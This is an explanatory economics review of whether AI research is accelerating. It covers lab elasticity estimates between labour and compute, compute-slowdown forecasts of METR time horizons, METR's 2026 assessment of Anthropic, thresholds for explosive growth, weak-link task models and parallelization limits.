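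A study of computer vision models concluded that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. Interpreted as a share of spending, this means capital would account for around 30% of the firm's research budget. Compute made up 59% to 88% of OpenAI's research budget in 2024, depending on the definitions, so research on frontier language models appears to be even more capital-intensive. The comparison is loose because the vision models came from published papers, while OpenAI's figures cover a company that was scaling up quickly.

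Capital intensity affects growth because firms can buy more chips when chips become more useful, whereas the number of researchers depends largely on population. Besiroglu and colleagues use an equation in which capital's exponent in research appears twice:

growth of ideas = (capital's exponent + labour's exponent) / (1 − capital's exponent − ideas' exponent) × growth of the workforce.

"Software as Ideas and Chips as Capital" illustrates the effect of capital's exponent with an example in which labour's exponent is 0.4 and that of existing ideas is 0.5. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 1% a year when capital's exponent is 0.05 and by 2% when it is 0.2. The higher exponent raises growth directly and also through a loop in which new ideas raise output, output pays for more capital, and the capital produces more ideas.

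This optimistic view of compute's role in research and the worry that compute will hold research back can both be right. Besiroglu and colleagues let the capital stock grow with output, while the worry concerns a year or two in which AI labour multiplies and the stock of chips can't keep up.

### Two estimates from AI laboratories

To find out how easily laboratories replace one input with the other, Whitfill and Wu looked at how the four AI laboratories in their data responded to prices. A firm that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible uses more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on the elasticity, σ:

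log(compute per researcher) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute).

If the relative price of compute halves, a laboratory uses 1.4 times as much compute per researcher when σ is 0.5, twice as much when σ is 1, and six times as much when σ is 2.58. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

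Their second specification gives the opposite answer. A small experiment that told researchers a lot about GPT-2 may tell them little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at or near the scale of its best model, which is proportional to

research compute / training compute of the best model.

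The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results come from the same spending. Suppose the price of compute halves while the best model grows tenfold. An operation then costs half as much, but an experiment at the scale of the best model costs five times as much. Over the decade studied, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and its share of research spending rose. If the input is compute, laboratories bought so much more as it became cheaper that their total spending on it rose, as would happen if compute and labor were substitutes. If the input is large experiments, laboratories kept paying for them as they became more expensive, which is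 what they would do if experiments and labor were complements.

The second specification is closer to how researchers describe their work, and it has some statistical support. Controlling for the size of the best model reduced the estimate from 2.58 to about zero, when it should have made no difference if raw compute were the right input. But the data are barely adequate for this test, because Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year.

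The number of large experiments therefore never changes in the data. Once the regression controls for training compute, the only remaining variation in compute per researcher comes from the number of staff. If staff numbers did not follow relative prices, the estimated elasticity would be zero regardless of its true value. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason.

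The ratio of a third is doubtful. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI suggest that experiments took several times as much compute as training in 2024, not a third as much, although the two sources may draw the line between training and research differently. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor everywhere, it doesn't bias either estimate, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would bias both.

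The first estimate also has problems. Compute prices fell fairly steadily while laboratories scaled up for many reasons, including the discovery that larger models work better, and the regression attributes much of that expansion to falling prices. Some of the wage data come from job advertisements, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Nobody has measured an elasticity near 1, but it is a reasonable working assumption that falls between two weak estimates.

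Whitfill and Cunningham also left the question open in another note for METR (2026). They list data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### When slower chip growth slows algorithms

The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives experiments the greatest possible importance by making research compute the only input to algorithmic progress. The paper forecasts METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

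With their parameter values, the model gives

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of research compute).

Here 0.454 is the return to effective compute, and 0.95 is r, roughly the value obtained from OpenAI's inputs. If both kinds of compute grow 3.8-fold a year, a continuous rate of 134%, the time horizon grows at a continuous rate of 119% a year and doubles every seven months, which matches the observed rate. If compute growth halves to 67%, the doubling time rises to 14 months.

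The usual accounting would credit algorithms with 49% of this growth and training compute with 51%. In the model, halving compute growth halves progress, because the algorithms themselves came from research compute. The shares would imply a loss of only about a quarter if algorithmic progress continued unchanged. They correctly describe past growth, but they can't be used to predict the effect of a slowdown in chip purchases. The slowdown would also affect algorithms quickly. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the adjustment at a matter of months while inputs grow as fast as they have been.

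In a test of the formula on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute raised the time horizon about 2.8-fold. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for how well compute was divided between model size and data. This supports the first half of the economic model, the return to training compute, but does not test the claim that algorithms depend on experiments alone.

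In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and put the growth in their number at OpenAI at 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67, the weight Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute. Swapping the weights of labour and compute makes little difference. At the growth rates above, the fall is 43% with one assignment and 47% with the other.

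The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. In the forecast, this slowdown delays agents that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards that harder goal happens during the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues state that the model excludes an acceleration driven by software alone. If AI researchers can replace experiments to any useful degree, the model's forecast holds only until there are enough of those researchers. The model also implies that growth in capabilities can't speed up for long unless growth in compute does too, and Anthropic has since become a test of this prediction.

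### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether bottlenecks would stop it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

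*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the study's list of evidence. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, the history of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

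The main public measurement is AECI. Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models affect this result, and thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its estimate as about 80%, with great uncertainty.

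METR had not expected this. It explains in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on scaling up compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. AI labour is the obvious candidate. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by August more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and that Claude had some part in about 90% of the staff's work.

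The staff's own estimates are much higher than the measured speed-up. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the company as a whole.

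The evidence that the pace doubled is stronger than the evidence for why it did, though it also has weaknesses. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress may be slower on other tasks. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. But METR notes that some growth rates had risen further very recently and that AECI has sometimes understated real-world gains.

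The redactions matter most for judging what caused the speed-up. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot recalculate METR's 80% figure.

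### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The forms of the ideas production function help show what METR's conclusion requires. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software has to account for the whole acceleration. If software had supplied 53% of capability growth, the central share in the previous section, software progress would have to become 2.9 times as fast to double the rate of capability growth. If software had supplied 80%, which fits a company that has scaled its training runs slowly, the required increase would be to about 2.3 times the old speed.

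With labour's exponent at 0.55, and research compute growing no faster than before, AI would need to make research labour between 4.4 and 7 times as productive, well below the 12-fold gain that employees report. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no gain in labour productivity would be enough, because software progress can at most double. Taken at face value, METR's study is therefore evidence against such strong complementarity between labour and compute. The evidence is not decisive, because at METR's low figure of 1.3, software progress would need to speed up only 1.4- to 1.6-fold, which is possible even with an elasticity of 0.5.

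The assumption about research compute is the weak point. METR's confident statement is about training compute, but a laboratory can expand its experiments without growing its training runs any faster. In a reply to the study, Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

Given the exponents above, raising research compute to k times its old trend level multiplies software progress by k^0.45. AI's share falls below half on a logarithmic scale only if k is at least 2.5 for a 2.3-fold speedup in software progress, or 3.3 for a 2.9-fold speedup.

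Anthropic's prospectus implies that, on an annual basis, its spending on research and development compute for the first half of 2026 is nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The two figures come from different sources, and the 2026 figure includes the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's staff, so the true growth in experiments could be quite different.

But k should be compared with how far research compute grew beyond its earlier trend, not with its total growth. As long as ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research compute every year just to keep progress steady, and Anthropic's was presumably already growing quickly before October 2025. If it had been growing threefold a year, it would have had to grow 7.5- to 10-fold in the following year to bring AI's share below half by this calculation. Tadepalli is right that excluding training compute does not exclude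 compute as a cause, but the public evidence doesn't show whether research compute rose far enough above its earlier trend to reduce AI's share to less than half.

METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research. Its 80% figure is for the pace in October 2026, by which time Claude was leading about a quarter of the research. An estimate of AI's contribution over the whole year should therefore be lower than 80%, even if METR is right about October.

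Anthropic's progress also still depends on its other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI systems that can speed up AI progress with no growth in human labour or training compute. A company that is still adding chips can't show that it has reached this point, no matter how much of its research AI does.

Dividing the credit between AI and compute is also a problem in itself, because the AIs doing the research run on chips. Suppose Anthropic's AI labour grew tenfold in a year because its software became 2.5 times as good and it ran agents on four times as many chips. METR's method would presumably count the whole gain as a contribution from AI, yet on a logarithmic scale 60% of it came from the additional chips. Those chips are separate from research compute, so they would not appear in k either. An estimate that 80% of the speed-up came from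 AI could therefore be correct even if chips were responsible for more than half of it.

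## What happens to growth when AI does research and production

Software and chips supply AI labour, which can improve software, design better chips and produce the output that pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues ask when this loop makes growth explosive, meaning that growth rates keep rising until the model's variables reach infinity in finite time, which they call a singularity. Their answer is a single inequality that adds up the feedback through every sector in which AI works and compares the total with 1.

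### Deriving the threshold

AI can work in production (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and general research (A). General research raises productivity in the whole economy. AI performs a share f of the tasks in each sector, written f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A. The symbol g denotes a continuous growth rate.

AI labour, C, is software multiplied by the chip stock, and in the long run the chip stock grows as fast as chip quality and output together. Therefore

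g_C = g_S + g_H + g_Y.

Effective labour in a sector is L^(1−f) × C^f, so 1% more AI labour raises it by f per cent. In research, each 1% of additional effort eventually raises the technology by r per cent. If the human workforce stays constant, then

g_S = f_S × r_S × g_C,

g_H = f_H × r_H × g_C,

g_A = f_A × r_A × g_C.

Output needs one more step, because production also uses ordinary capital, K, with an exponent of α:

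g_Y = g_A + α × g_K + (1−α) × f_Y × g_C.

On a balanced path ordinary capital grows as fast as output. Replacing g_K with g_Y and solving gives

g_Y = f_Y × g_C + g_A / (1−α).

Here 1−α is labour's share of output. Dividing by it accounts for the extra capital that a more productive economy accumulates. Every term on the right of the equation for AI labour is now a multiple of AI labour's own growth:

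g_C = [f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α)] × g_C.

The sum in brackets is the strength of the feedback. Suppose it is 0.5, and hiring more human researchers raises AI labour by 1%. The better technology and higher output that follow raise AI labour by another 0.5%, then by 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the sum is 0.9, the total is 10%. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the total has no limit. Growth is explosive when

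f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1.

The r's capture diminishing returns to research. If a technology's ideas quickly become harder to find, its r is low and it adds little to the sum, however much of the research AI does.

### How much automation it takes

Davidson and colleagues set r at 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, with a labour share of 0.6. If AI does the same share f of the tasks in every sector, the sum is

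f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53) = 7.53 × f,

which exceeds 1 once f is above 13%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r.

| Where AI works | r_S = 1, r_H = 5 | r_S = 1, r_H = 1 | r_S = 1.8, r_H = 5 | r_S = 1.8, r_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sector | 13% | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| Production only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
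| General research only | Never | Never | Never | Never |

With r_S at 1.2, the low end of the central estimates based on published papers, the threshold for software alone is 83%. Automating general research alone is never enough, because its term reaches only 0.53 even when AI does all of it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) likewise concludes that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, but automating research alone might not.

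Two thirds of the 7.53 comes from chip research, so the 13% threshold depends mostly on an r of 5 taken from the history of Moore's law. That value attributes all progress in chips to people, although chip companies also spend heavily on equipment. If human thought accounts for 60% of what goes into chip research, the r for chips falls to 3, and the threshold for automation everywhere rises to 18%. An r of 1 for chips raises the threshold to 28%. That r is probably too pessimistic for the next few years, but the 28% threshold is useful because it does not depend on Moore's law continuing.

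There is as much reason to doubt the form L^(1−f) × C^f as the r's. In the calibration of Davidson and colleagues, AI labour grows by about 150% a year (110% from software, 37% from chip quality and 3% from output). If AI did 5% of production tasks, effective labour would grow by 7.5% a year and output by 4.5%, before counting any additional capital. This would more than double the growth of an economy that normally grows by 3%. World output has shown no such acceleration, so either AI's share of production is still well below 5%, or the form exaggerates what cheap AI labour adds when people do most of the tasks.

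For software, a rough comparison with the present is possible. If AI did 26% of all software research, its share of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, the feedback would be

0.26 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.59.

That is well short of the threshold, though it would multiply the effect of any outside push on AI labour by 2.4.

### Why chips and software count alike

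Better chips help only as buyers install them. Yet g_S and g_H enter the threshold in the same way, because the threshold depends on how much each round of progress adds to the next, not on how long the round takes. The installation delay also does not grow as the loop speeds up, because faster growth in purchases makes old chips unimportant sooner.

Chip research has a second, longer delay. Ideas in this field get harder to find only slowly, which makes its r high but also makes progress slow to reach its steady rate. Suppose λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1 in both fields, and the growth rate of effort permanently doubles. Chip quality would eventually grow by 74% a year instead of 37%, but the rate would be only 50% after five years and 60% after ten. Software growth would eventually rise from 110% to 220% a year, and would reach 198% after just one year.

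The 20% threshold for chip research is therefore a condition for growth to explode eventually, possibly decades later. It is little help in predicting growth over the next five years. Full automation of software research would have most of its effect within that time.

### Robots and chip factories

The inequality has no separate term for chip factories. They are part of production, where AI's share f_Y includes physical work such as laying pipes and servicing machines. Software running on chips can't do these jobs without a robot, and the formula for AI labour has no term for a robot's body, so the body has to be counted as ordinary capital.

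The Forethought research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats chip production as a separate feedback loop, alongside software and chip technology. Its case for acceleration is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so doubling inputs at least doubles output. If the robots also improve robot technology, output more than doubles. Scarce minerals could work against this, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarce materials.

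The inequality gives the same result. Full automation of production makes f_Y contribute exactly 1, and full automation of general research adds 0.53, for a total of 1.53 before counting software or chip design. Human population grew in a similar way before modern times, when more people farmed more land and found better ways of farming it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

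The three researchers gave rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Feedback loops | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

To combine the loops, they add up the values of r, as the inequality does when every f is 1. For chip technology, they start from 5 and multiply by 0.6 for the share of human thought. They then double the result because more computing also allows companies to train more capable models, though the factor of two is a guess. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will already have been made.

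If the loops succeeded or failed independently, the odds for all three combined would be 97%. The odds for the combined loops are lower because, according to Forethought, the loops share weak points. For example, both chip loops would suffer if extra computing stopped producing more intelligence, and all three loops would suffer if more intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

### The six-year simulation

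To see how soon growth could explode, Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Starting from the recent growth rates of software and chip quality, the economy reaches a singularity within six years. The scenario assumes this level of automation and doesn't predict when it will happen, so the six years begin when software research is fully automated.

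The feedback in this scenario is

1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33.

Software research alone contributes 1, which equals the threshold, so any automation elsewhere takes the total above it. Almost all the excess comes from chip research. Production and general research together add 0.08, so the loop in which a richer economy buys more chips has a small effect here.

When AI does the same share of the tasks in every sector, the singularity comes after 16 years with 15% automation and after 9 years with 20%. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but its figure caption has them right, since more automation can't delay the singularity.) With 20% automation everywhere, the feedback is 1.51, which is stronger than in the six-year scenario, yet the singularity takes longer to arrive. This is probably because most of the feedback comes through chip research, which responds slowly.

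The result is sensitive to a few numbers. With r_S at 0.8, the value for the chess engine Stockfish, the feedback falls to 1.13. If r_H is also 1, it falls to 0.93 and growth does not explode. Including research compute, which the model leaves out, also lowers the feedback. If experiments have an exponent of 0.45 in software research, the feedback is 1.02, so close to the threshold that an explosion would be very slow or absent. Higher values of r_S, which the evidence also allows, would raise the feedback.

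The last stretch of the simulation can't happen as the equations describe it. As the date of infinity approaches, the chip stock has to double within weeks, but a chip factory takes about two years to build. Suppose instead that factories hold the growth of the chip stock at 40% a year. With r_S at 1 and AI doing all the research, better software supplies exactly enough extra AI labour to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. What remains is

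growth of S = v × (research chips)^λ,

where v is a constant. If λ is 0.5, and software starts at 110% a year, its growth rate rises by about a fifth each year and reaches 365% after six years. Software would then improve nearly 40-fold in a year instead of threefold. There would be no singularity, but for anybody living through those six years the difference from the simulation might not be obvious until near the end.

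The equations also put no physical limit on software, so the simulation is best read as an estimate of when growth would become too fast for the model to describe.

### When people still do some of the tasks

In the form L^(1−f) × C^f, enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of people in any task. This implies that a hospital with a fixed number of nurses could treat any number of patients if it had enough AI diagnosis. It seems more realistic to assume that the tasks people still do set a limit.

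Economists do this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, below 1. If σ is 0.5, and managers divide people and AI sensibly among the tasks, the formula becomes

effective labour = 1 / [f²/C + (1−f)²/L].

The table sets human labour, L, at 1.

| AI's share of tasks | AI labour | Effective labour | Gain from 1% more AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50% |
| 50% | 10 | 3.6 | 0.09% |
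| 50% | 100 | 4.0 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 100 | 55 | 0.45% |

In the first three rows, AI does half the tasks. Effective labour can't rise above 4 however much AI labour there is, and each further 1% of AI labour adds less. The threshold for explosive growth has to use the last column in place of f. With the original values of r, growth is explosive only if 1% more AI labour raises effective labour by at least 0.13% in every sector. The increase falls below this once there is about 6.5 times as much AI labour as human labour, so an explosion that began with half of all tasks automated would die out.

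In the last row AI has taken over most of the remaining tasks, and its influence is almost back to where it began. Bottlenecks therefore do not overturn the result of Davidson and colleagues as long as automation advances fast enough. For the task form used here, the required speed follows from keeping AI's influence constant when people do only a small share of the tasks:

rate at which the human share shrinks = (1−σ) × growth of AI labour per person.

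If AI labour grows by 150% a year and σ is 0.5, the human share has to shrink at a continuous rate of 75% a year, so it roughly halves every year. If σ is 0.3, the share has to end each year 65% lower than it began. During an explosion, AI labour grows ever faster, so automation has to speed up too.

In the simple form, AI's present share of the tasks is enough to determine whether growth will settle down. With bottlenecks, growth could still settle down even if AI did 95% of the tasks, if people kept doing the last 5%.

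### Is automation fast enough in AI research?

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI tested a closely related condition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The setting is an AI company with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Progress accelerates without limit only if two returns are both above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of AI's efficiency / growth of research labour,

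capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / [(1−σ) × growth of research labour].

Efficiency here is the work a unit of inference compute does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. Neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows.

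Tadepalli pools four estimates to get continuous efficiency growth of 92% a year, then divides that by the 86% growth in research staff, which gives 1.07.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so the estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The horizon has grown at a continuous rate of 193% a year since 2023, and about 46% of this growth came from software. Tadepalli assumes that AI takes over research tasks in order of length. In METR's set of 96 tasks with timed human attempts, the share of work in tasks above a given length falls by about 1.31% for every 1% increase in that length. So each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and software progress alone shrinks the human share at

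1.31 × 0.46 × 193% ≈ 116% a year.

With a σ of 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

On these figures, AI research is being automated fast enough to meet even the stricter conditions above, which are 75% a year for a σ of 0.5 and 105% for a σ of 0.3. But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with a clear result. AI may not get better at choosing a research direction, or at persuading colleagues to drop one, just because it can complete longer programming tasks. The statistical range is also wide, and at its low end, 0.52 instead of 1.31, the human share shrinks at only 46% a year.

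Efficiency is the tighter of the two conditions. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published estimates. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else combined.

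The 1.07 may also be too high, because it is calculated with staff as the only research input. The same efficiency progress gives 0.80 when measured against the 115% growth that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI's staff and compute together. Tadepalli leaves experiments out to study only whether AI thought can replace human thought.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

For the whole economy, the historical evidence points to much slower automation. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied American industries with a task model in which σ is 0.3. They call the tasks weak links because the scarcest task limits total output.

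Their formula for the gain from doing some tasks infinitely well is

new output / old output = [1 / (1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks now. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, and this work accounts for a third of output, the gain would be just under 20%. With σ at 0.75 it would be more than threefold. The result is thus very sensitive to an elasticity that nobody has measured for tasks that AI has only begun to do. These figures also leave out any effect on research.

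Automation plays a larger role in the historical part of the paper. Between 1950 and 2023, machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in American business productivity would not have happened, even with the same improvement in machines. Most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines that were improving quickly. This fits well with the speed condition of Davidson and colleagues, which also makes growth depend on automation continuing to spread.

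But the measured share of tasks done by people fell slowly, from 67% to 19% in 73 years, or about 1.7% a year. Tadepalli estimates a rate nearly 70 times as fast for AI research. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is about which of these rates will apply to the rest of the economy once AI is good enough. Some of the gap reflects a real difference, because software research happens entirely on computers, while most industries also involve physical work.

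The measurement of automation, which Jones and Tonetti call heroic, is the weakest part of the evidence. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in various years. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over workers in business as a whole drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulated the future in two ways. In the first, AI continues the historical trends of American business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

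Their model has a threshold much like that of Davidson and colleagues. Growth eventually explodes if the feedback, Φ, is above 1:

Φ = r × [θ_L + θ_K × k/(1−k)].

Here r is the return to research, set at one third. θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which workers and machines improve when ideas grow by 1%, and k is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. The feedback is 0.95 in the continuation-of-history case and 2.06 in the computer case.

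The historical case is therefore much closer to explosive growth than its slow path suggests. If machines had gained on workers by 3.9 points a year instead of 3.6, Φ would have reached 1. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, though only after a very long transition.

A high Φ does not bring a quick explosion either. For a single variable that feeds on itself, the time to infinity is

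1 / [(Φ − 1) × initial growth rate].

With a Φ of 2.06 and growth of 4.2%, the rule gives 23 years, which weak links lengthen to about 40 in the full simulation. If growth started at 110% a year, the rate at which software improves, the rule would give less than a year. This difference in starting growth explains a large part of the gap from the six-year result. Jones and Tonetti start from the growth of the whole economy and do not separate software from other machines, so their model has no sector already tripling its productivity every year.

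For that reason, their model may understate what AI research can do. It is probably a better guide to the effects outside the AI industry, where the gains from better software still depend on nurses, electricians and planning offices. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links have been automated, which delays the large gains.

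A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), argues the opposite. It discusses a later version of the paper, which uses a σ of 0.2 and in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, arguing that general-purpose robots will reach human level around 2030 and that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. Energy and materials would then limit growth. The point about σ is correct within the model, where growth explodes if machines can do every task. The forecast depends on the date for robots, and the evidence for that date is mainly METR's time horizons, which measure software work, and some promising results on robot dexterity.

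Historical data can't show whether some tasks will always need people. In the historical calibration of Jones and Tonetti, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything and falls towards 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need people. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

### How much research can happen at once

If AI fully automated research, no tasks would be left for humans, but some steps would still have to be done in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) works out what follows if current technology limits how many researchers can be useful at once.

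Trammell gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times, so no number of extra engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. A good simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate on one project, are an example from AI.

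With this limit, research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the researchers available, R, and the number that current technology can put to use, P. The equation for software becomes

growth of S = v × (smaller of R and P)^λ × S^(−β).

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 AI researchers (R) but can use only 1,000 of them productively (P). Doubling its chips would not speed up its research. Whether software growth speeds up or slows down depends on how much P rises as software improves. Let λ and β both be 0.5, so that r is 1. If P grows by half each time software doubles, the growth rate of software falls by 13% with each doubling. If P doubles, the growth rate stays constant. If P triples, the growth rate rises by 22% with each doubling, until P catches up with R.

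Trammell draws the same distinctions in general terms. An explosion happens as usual if parallelization technology keeps up with research effort, and more slowly if it lags somewhat. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Software having improved faster than research inputs in the past is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, although slower improvement would still count against one.

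Experiments and coordination limit AI research. Faster chips would shorten each training run, but more chips only allow more runs at once, because parts of a run have to wait for earlier parts. A million AI researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. This is easier for them than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to give a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit.

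Very similar copies are also likely to make similar mistakes, so the millionth copy is less useful than the first. Developers could eventually train AI teams to think in more varied ways than human teams do. AI researchers might also get better at choosing experiments, which would speed up research without requiring more experiments.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a related limit, a minimum time for each generation of improvements. With this limit, growth would first speed up as AI took over research, then continue at a much faster but constant rate, and finally slow as technology approached its limits. If each generation doubled the quality of software and took at least a month, software could improve at most 4,096-fold in a year, which is far faster than today's progress but not a singularity.

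These limits apply to research but not to production, where a second factory can repeat the work of the first. The threshold terms for software, chip research and general research may therefore shrink as AI labour grows, while f_Y keeps its full value. A large economy of robots and chip factories could still grow explosively after research has reached its maximum speed, though only as fast as it can build.

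Nobody has yet measured how much AI research speeds up when more of the work is done in parallel. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model with less computing, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. The time limit matters because over a longer period progress would also slow as the easy improvements ran out, and the results would mix this effect with the limits of parallel work.
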